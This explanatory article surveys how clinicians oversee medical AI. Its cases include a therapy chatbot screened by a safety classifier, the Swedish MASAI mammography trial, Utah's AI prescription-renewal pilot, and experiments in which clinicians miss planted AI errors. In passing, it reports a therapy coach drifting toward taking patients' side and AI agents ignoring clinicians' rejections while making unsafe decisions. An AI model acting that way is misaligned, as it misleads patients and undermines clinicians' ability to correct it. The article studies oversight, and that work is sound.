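Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, lets its patients talk to an AI coach between therapy sessions. No clinician approves the coach's replies. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations over about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day.

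They argue that clinicians who had to review everything would lose concentration and miss rare but serious errors, but they did not test this on their own coach. Cost alone would not rule out full review, since reading every conversation at five minutes each would take about 97 hours a day, the work of a dozen clinicians on eight-hour shifts. Approving every reply before the patient sees it would be much harder, because someone who wanted help at midnight would have to wait for a clinician.

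Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it not to diagnose, recommend medication, guide trauma processing or handle a crisis. They also wrote test conversations in which a simulated patient gradually reveals a problem. In one, a patient who asks for help with anxiety turns out to be taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

During a real conversation, a separate language model checks each message for signs of danger. If it finds a lower-level concern, the coach asks about the patient's safety and offers resources. If it detects something more serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist. The therapist, who can read the conversation, decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also switch the coach off for one patient or all of their patients.

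Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and psychologists and clinical social workers read a selection. They give priority to safety events and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of conversations the program has not flagged. Their review comes too late to change what the coach wrote, but their findings can change how it handles later conversations.

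Reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's threshold. They also noticed that the coach increasingly took patients' side when they described arguments with other people. The team traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and shortened its memory. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked, and that the first did not weaken detection of genuine concerns, but they give no figures for either change.

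Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags therefore help direct attention, but they may still miss most of the problems. If the program flagged a tenth of all conversations, the share of poor conversations among the flagged ones would be

(4 × 0.10) / (4 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

The other 69% would be among the unflagged conversations, of which clinicians read only a random sample. The paper doesn't report what proportion of conversations was flagged or how many clinicians read, so the actual share could be much higher or lower.

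The paper also reports that patients' language became more positive in 61.9% of conversations. The study used a language model to assess this and had no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence that the coach helped. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their account helps explain how such a system works, but an independent team would need to establish how many dangerous conversations it misses.

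### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence about outcomes. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial tested whether an AI score could be used to identify the mammograms that needed only one reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which a commercial program, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1–9, and two read those that score 10. If the program fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

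The radiologists can see the score from the start. For examinations that score 8 or more, the program also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist first reads the images without these marks. When there are two readers, the second can see the first one's assessment, which was already normal practice in the region. A reader who is unsure can refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. Radiologists always make the final decision on recalling a woman for more tests. Only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging may read alone.

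The researchers showed radiologists the AI score knowing that it could cause automation bias. They wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" and expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones.

An interim safety analysis of about 80,000 women showed how well the score sorted the examinations. The table covers the women in the AI group who received a score.

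| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The AI group needed 46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 in the group with standard double reading, a reduction of 44.3%. The researchers had told the radiologists to recall women whom the program placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but the radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

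*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

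Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the first result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced these cancers, but it does show that the new arrangement met its target of no more than a 20% increase while requiring far fewer readings.

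MASAI compared two complete arrangements, so it does not show how much the score, the marks and the radiologists' judgement each contributed. All the readings were done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one AI program and one type of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time. In the interim analysis, the AI group had more cancers confined to the milk ducts (60, compared with 38), some of which might never have caused harm.

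### Utah's review in three stages

Every mammogram in MASAI still had at least one human reader. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot of AI prescription renewals under an agreement with the state, which has waived some of its usual rules. The pilot has a plan to end review of every case.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

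The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three phases of review. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft".

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
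| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The biggest change comes between phases one and two. Physicians still review every case in phase two, but a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time they do. The pilot therefore moves from a human in the loop to a human on the loop before it reduces the number of cases reviewed.

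Physicians licensed in Utah check whether the decision was appropriate and whether the system took an accurate history and screened properly for drug interactions. The system logs each step for them, but the agreement does not require it to have the patient's full medical record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the state should make access to that record a condition of the pilot.

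In every phase, the system must refer cases to a physician if they are complex, contain conflicting information or raise safety concerns. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. In phase one, a physician who disagrees with the AI can stop the renewal. The agreement does not specify what must happen when a reviewer later finds a bad renewal, such as how quickly someone must contact the patient.

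Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and refusals. Its agreement with the state makes this rate one of the benchmarks but sets no minimum that the company must reach before the next phase. The state can end the agreement at any time.

The first 250 patients also provide limited evidence of safety. If one renewal in 500 contained a serious error and each patient had one renewal, the chance of seeing no serious errors in the first 250 would be about 61%. Across all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it would be about 8%. The list of permitted medicines has more than 170 entries, including blood thinners and a heart-rhythm drug, and many of them may hardly appear in phase one. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes a stricter rule, with physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement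 sets the number by patients, regardless of drug class.

The pilot was still in phase one about three months after launch, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a spring 2026 status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

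In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board objected that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew medicines without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill. News From The States reported that the state declined to suspend the pilot but could change or cancel the pilot if it failed its safety benchmarks.

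The state's reply was a fair defence of phase one but did not address the board's concern about later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to designs like this because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Doctronic's best counterargument is that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the system's questions could be more thorough than current practice. Most Utah counties are also short of primary care doctors, and a patient who waits too long for a renewal may run out of medicine.

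In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. By October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, described a wider programme that included Doctronic and three other companies, with two large health systems signed on.

### A signature on the visit note

Many hospitals and clinics now use software that drafts the medical note from the audio of a consultation. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, which is a much less detailed safeguard than those in the four systems above.

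*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) calls clinician review of generated notes a fragile safeguard. Clinicians may spot an invented symptom, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. They may check the note from memory, sometimes after several similar consultations. Their employer also bought the software to save time, so a careful check can look like a waste of time.

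Errors can create work for people who were not at the consultation. If a doctor says a scan might be worth considering and the draft records that the patient needs one, the clerk who books it cannot tell that the doctor had not decided.

Unlike a g-AMIE reviewer, the clinician was present for the conversation, which is an important advantage. Preston and colleagues also acknowledge early studies in which clinicians spent less time updating notes and felt less overworked. Their article is a viewpoint and does not measure how many errors clinicians miss. They recommend that organisations decide when clinicians check the draft, how much time they get and what information they can use. A transcript beside the draft, as in g-AMIE's cockpit, would at least let the clinician check it against something other than memory.

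### Contracts before stop rules

Hospitals can also introduce a tool before deciding how to monitor it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks back at two AI projects at George Eliot Hospital in England, one for detecting fractures and one for prostate MRI scans. It scores how much of a safety checklist each project had completed when it went live or began its pilot.

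Both projects scored 100% for information governance and 80% for procurement, liability and financial risk. For monitoring, evaluation and rules on when to stop using the tool, the fracture project scored 40% and the prostate project 20%. In the fracture project, staff had no clear way to resolve disagreements between the AI and a clinician. The hospital developed its monitoring arrangements only in response to problems.

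These scores are rough because each of the three areas had only five or six items, and people familiar with the projects did the scoring without independent raters. The team had also built the checklist from problems in these same projects, so it was bound to find some of them. Still, staff had little obvious reason to exaggerate their own hospital's gaps. A tool often needs a contract and a privacy assessment before it can go live, but a missing stop rule may cause no trouble until the tool starts to fail.

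### Every case, a sample or a trigger

Clinicians can review every output, a random sample, or only those that a score or rule selects. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. As in the earlier example, reviewers correct 60% of the wrong outputs they see and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. The table compares full review with a random 5% sample and with a trigger that selects 10% of outputs, including 70 of the 100 errors. In all three cases, reviewers can still change the outputs they see.

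| | Every output | Random 5% | Triggered 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 3 | 42 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 198 | about 10 | about 19 |
| Errors that no clinician sees | 0 | 95 | 30 |

Full review takes the most time, but it is the only arrangement that gives a clinician a chance to catch every error. However, reviewers see and accept 40 errors, which look the same in the records as correct outputs. With a tool this accurate, reviewers also introduce more errors than they correct, as they did with the better tool in the earlier example.

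Reviewing a random sample of outputs takes little effort but prevents very little harm, especially when the review happens after the output has taken effect. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the tool makes errors across all cases. That estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors, and a small sample may contain no examples of a rare but serious error. In phase three of the Utah pilot, 90–95% of renewals would fall outside the monthly sample, although some of those would still reach a physician through the referral rules.

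A trigger finds many more errors per hour of review if it selects the right cases, but it misses errors that the program choosing the cases rates as safe. In MASAI, the same program helps to find cancers and determines how many radiologists read each examination, so a cancer it fails to detect can receive a low score and only one reader. MASAI limits this risk by having at least one radiologist read every examination. Grow Therapy has no such minimum, so its random sample of unflagged conversations is an important check on its flags.

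That check can take a lot of work. In the example, the trigger leaves 30 errors among 9,000 unselected outputs, or one in 300. Reviewers who read 500 of those outputs would expect to find only one or two errors. To find ten, they would have to read about 3,000, a third of the outputs that the trigger was supposed to spare them.

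## Do clinicians catch the errors of medical AI?

Hospitals find it hard to measure how many AI errors their clinicians catch, because during an ordinary review nobody knows which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the clinicians correct. In most of these experiments, clinicians miss a large share of the errors, although most studies of clinicians working with AI report benefits.

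### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an accurate diagnostic AI starts to malfunction. Each of 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. Participants were told beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

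Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Another 19 were resident physicians, who still work under supervision, and 11 were more experienced doctors. The results did not differ by experience, although 11 experienced doctors may be too few to show a difference.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means participants accepted 42% of them.

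Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before a machine's answer can influence them. It did not help, and in the last block these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in a single block could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that judging first lowers scores.

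The judging-first group gave their first answers without help. The accuracy of those answers stayed about the same across all four blocks, so tiredness or harder sounds are unlikely to explain the decline. Participants had reached correct answers and then abandoned them. They also became less confident in their first answers, even though these were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

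### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight works. A clinician with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than a clinician without AI. The table applies both standards to the experiment.

| Block | AI alone | Participants with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unaided participants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
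| 1 | 90% | 81% | No | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

No block met both standards, and a clinician could meet either one without using the tool well. Tossing a coin would be enough to beat the AI in the last block. A clinician who ignored the tool completely would never do worse than an unaided clinician, but the hospital would gain nothing from buying it.

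In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI. It was right on nine of the ten sounds, while they scored 81%. They must have overruled between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake, which is far more than the 2% in the earlier worked examples.

The later blocks suggest that review has some value. In the last block, participants rejected 280 of the 480 wrong recommendations. If a hospital had let this AI decide alone, every one of those sounds would have been misclassified. But the same participants would have done even better without the AI.

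The experiment took place in a quiet room with no patient, no other clinical information and an AI whose performance collapsed within 40 cases. Faults may be subtler in practice, and clinics are busier, which would probably make detection harder. But a doctor in practice may later learn that a patient's diagnosis was wrong, while the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe includes no such feedback.

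Feedback may not be enough for clinicians to catch an AI's errors either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into high and low sensitivity to a medicine. The physicians could see from the results that both groups responded alike, but struggled to learn that the AI's classification was wrong.

### Wrong drafts and wrong advice

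Doctors also miss errors in text they are supposed to check. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed any given error. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

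The study had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it does not show whether the drafts led to more errors than ordinary practice. Researchers who compared AI-generated replies with real ones concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

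*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Ashoo (2026), describes a September 2026 study in which detection was lower still. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters found 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 13% of them found none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

Physicians trained in AI can also follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had planted errors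 in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in reasoning scores on those cases was about 28 percentage points.

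Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap may come from physicians misled by the planted errors, and some from physicians who would have gone wrong anyway but could have been helped by correct advice. The trial cannot separate these two effects.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why that distinction matters. In this randomised simulation, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the comparison group, the AI ran in the background where physicians couldn't see it, and when its suggestion was wrong, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Doctors and the AI evidently found some of the same cases hard, so the 57% can't all be attributed to over-reliance. The difference between the two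 groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Experience gives clinicians some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

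| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a tool that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

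Clinicians differ in how readily they defer to AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall and followed correct advice more often than incorrect. The dermatologists were judging skin images, and specialists may trust their own judgment more within their specialty.

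Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word is probably easier to catch than a wrong dose in a fluent sentence, because it often makes the sentence nonsensical.

### Telling an AI agent that it is wrong

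When an AI system makes a series of decisions about a patient, the clinician has to notice any error and then get the system back on course. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, studied this with 300 patient cases, most involving heart patients admitted to hospital. They released each patient's information in stages. At every stage, an AI system had to choose tests and treatments and decide where the patient should go next, using only what was known by then. Up to seven systems worked on each set of cases.

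Clinicians rated a sample of AI decisions for potential harm. In cases from one Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm, such as omitting an urgent treatment. A doctor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would have approved all of those runs.

The researchers then returned to the first serious error in a run and tried different kinds of feedback. In one message, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reasons for it. The table shows the results for 150 errors that clinicians reviewed.

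| | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Pressing a "reject" button therefore left the error in place about three times in four. Corrections with an explanation worked much better, but they were more often followed by a new unsafe problem. Only 39.6% of the runs with an explained correction ended safely, meaning that the error was fixed, the decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared. Chen and colleagues think the systems may have kept following a correction after new test results made it out of date. A doctor who corrects such a system may also need to check its next few decisions.

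The study used past records, and the researchers found the errors themselves, so it does not show how often a busy doctor would spot them. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors and agreed little on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.16).

### Why most studies still find benefits

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and classed the results of 121 (86%) as positive. A result could count as positive if performance improved, work got faster or users simply accepted the tool. Fifty-four of the 140 studies did not compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well human-AI collaboration works.

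Most of the evidence concerns diagnosis, which 88 studies examined. Of the 73 with measurable outcomes, 39 mainly measured accuracy, 12 sensitivity and 9 time or efficiency. Studies of treatment decisions came closer to measuring what patients care about, but only 4 of 26 judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths. Few studies of any kind checked whether a better diagnosis changed the patient's treatment.

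These positive results are compatible with the experiments in which clinicians missed planted errors. Suppose a doctor alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 90 right. If the doctor accepts everything the AI recommends, the doctor's score rises to 90, and a study would report a large benefit even though the doctor caught none of the AI's ten errors. Researchers who compare only total scores can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who agrees with everything.

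*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often clinicians were right when they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. In this study, clinicians corrected their own errors with the AI's help much more often than they caught the AI's errors. They made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation. With the AI, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They had initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they then accepted its answer, and in 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

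Research in working clinics is rarer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians inside the electronic record. Chen and colleagues, who cite this work, report that 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation. A harmful recommendation in the record does not prove that the patient was harmed. Still, this result is closer to those of the simulations than the optimistic count of 140 studies would suggest.

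The same research group then ran a randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions and notes but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. ReachMD reports a 14-day treatment failure rate of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. These low rates left little room for improvement. Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, this one measured patient outcomes, but it tested clinicians and the tool together and did not measure how well clinicians reviewed the tool's advice.

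### When the AI alone is more accurate

If an AI is right more often than the clinician who checks it, the clinician's changes may do more harm than good. Dispute over this became prominent after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use a language model did not score significantly better than those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

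One reading is that the physicians failed to use good advice, and other results fit this. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the AI were usually wrong, and physicians who edited g-AMIE's work worsened more of its diagnoses than they improved. Strong and colleagues cite a reliability analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the human and the AI, is uncommon.

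Another possible explanation is that physicians had not yet learned to work with the tool. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a later randomised trial in which physicians with a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than colleagues without one, and spent more time on each case. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial in which a structured way of working with the AI improved diagnosis. These trials show that AI can help physicians, but a hospital deciding whether to drop physician review needs to know how physicians with AI compare with the AI alone.

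Written cases also favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and typed them up. In a clinic, the doctor may know that the patient is confused about which tablets they take, but the AI can't detect this from the record. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still prevent the most serious errors.

The best argument for keeping a reviewer is that the AI might break. In the heart-sound experiment, review lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58 points when the AI was always wrong. If those were the only two possibilities, the AI would have to be completely broken for about 13% of cases before review improved accuracy overall. A hospital whose tool failed that often should stop using it. Better reviewers, or errors that differ greatly in seriousness, would change the calculation.

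Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can use monitoring tools to track changes across many patients. If an AI has a long record of outperforming clinicians at a narrow task, monitoring it and reviewing selected cases could plausibly be safer than having a clinician check every output. The case for checking every output is much stronger when the clinician has information that the AI lacks, or when a single error could be fatal.

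### What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Researchers have tried several ways to make review more effective. One is to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. This failed in the heart-sound experiment, but that was one task with a yes-or-no answer. It might work better where clinicians have to write down their reasons or can draw on other information about the patient.

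Training is a common suggestion. Strong and colleagues found that 35 of their 140 studies identified training and introduction to the tool as helpful, and that targeted training went with better performance, particularly among novices. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken 20 hours of training, and they still showed automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the trial does not support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference to the bias.

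Explanations are the most popular design remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Strong and colleagues examined 53 studies of explanations and displays of uncertainty, of which 38 reported that these features made outputs easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, because some explanations added mental effort or led users to trust the AI too much. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this.

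An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Beginners may be especially easy to mislead because they have less knowledge to check an explanation against.

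The layout of an explanation seems to matter less for accuracy. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text on 22 general practitioners diagnosing lung disease. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although it changed how long the doctors took and how much they trusted the AI. But the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so a better format could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

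Uncertainty displays are meant to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested coloured maps that marked the uncertain parts of a program's outlines of diseased tissue. Nine physicians reviewed the outlines faster with the maps, and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. When the program had plainly failed, the maps flagged the faulty regions 80% of the time. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if the physicians still slowed down over the bad outlines. The physician test measured trust, ratings of quality and review time, but not how many errors the physicians corrected.

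The most encouraging result comes from the Pakistani team's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a score based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

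The trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The errors may also have been easier for the traffic light to flag than those in practice, because the researchers deliberately put them into ChatGPT's recommendations and the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Real errors often come from cases that are hard for every model, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

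A more drastic option is to withhold the AI's recommendation in some cases. *From model failure to system harm* cites work in which this reduced automation bias. Withholding the recommendation lets the clinician decide independently when seeing it would do more harm than good, but the system has to identify those cases.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer must also be able to do the task without AI, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can point out suspicious growths. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which endoscopists detected fewer precancerous growths in examinations without AI after their centres had begun to use it.

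The main criticism is that the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in the patients or the workload could also explain the fall. A stronger test would randomise doctors to use the tool or not, then have all of them work without it at regular intervals. Strong and colleagues found that few of their 140 studies mentioned the loss of skill, and that none evaluated it systematically over time.

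The concern is still reasonable, because checking gives less practice than doing. A radiologist who once searched every film for nodules may now mostly confirm or dismiss the ones a program has marked. Schlicker and colleagues think judging first might help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment. Judging first would take more time, and a hospital might not see the benefit for years.

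Loss of skill could also distort measurements of oversight. Suppose unaided doctors were right 80% of the time when a hospital bought an AI tool, but only 72% of the time five years later. If doctors using the tool are now right 75% of the time, they do better than unaided doctors today but worse than unaided doctors did before the tool arrived. A hospital that never measured the original 80% would conclude that the tool had improved accuracy.

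## What do studies report about clinician oversight?

Few readers can test how well a hospital's clinicians catch AI errors, so most have to judge oversight from published studies, where the headline counts can look reassuring. In *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies from 2023 and 2024 and checked whether they reported human oversight. They found that 26 (93%) "reported human involvement in system design, operation, or evaluation".

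That definition covers doctors who helped write a model's instructions, graded its answers for the study, or checked its output before treating a patient, but only the last of these is clinical review.

### What people did in the lung-cancer studies

Zhong and colleagues list each model's inputs and outputs and how the researchers measured the results. The table shows four of the 26 studies.

| The model's task | What people contributed |
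|---|---|
| Answer common questions about lung cancer surgery | Ratings of the answers on a five-point scale |
| Decide which patients qualify for a clinical trial | Their own sorting of the patients, for comparison |
| Work out the stage of a cancer from scan reports | Six readers did the same task, for comparison |
| Predict the radiation dose for a treatment plan | Physicians' findings, treatment goals and precautions, as part of the input |

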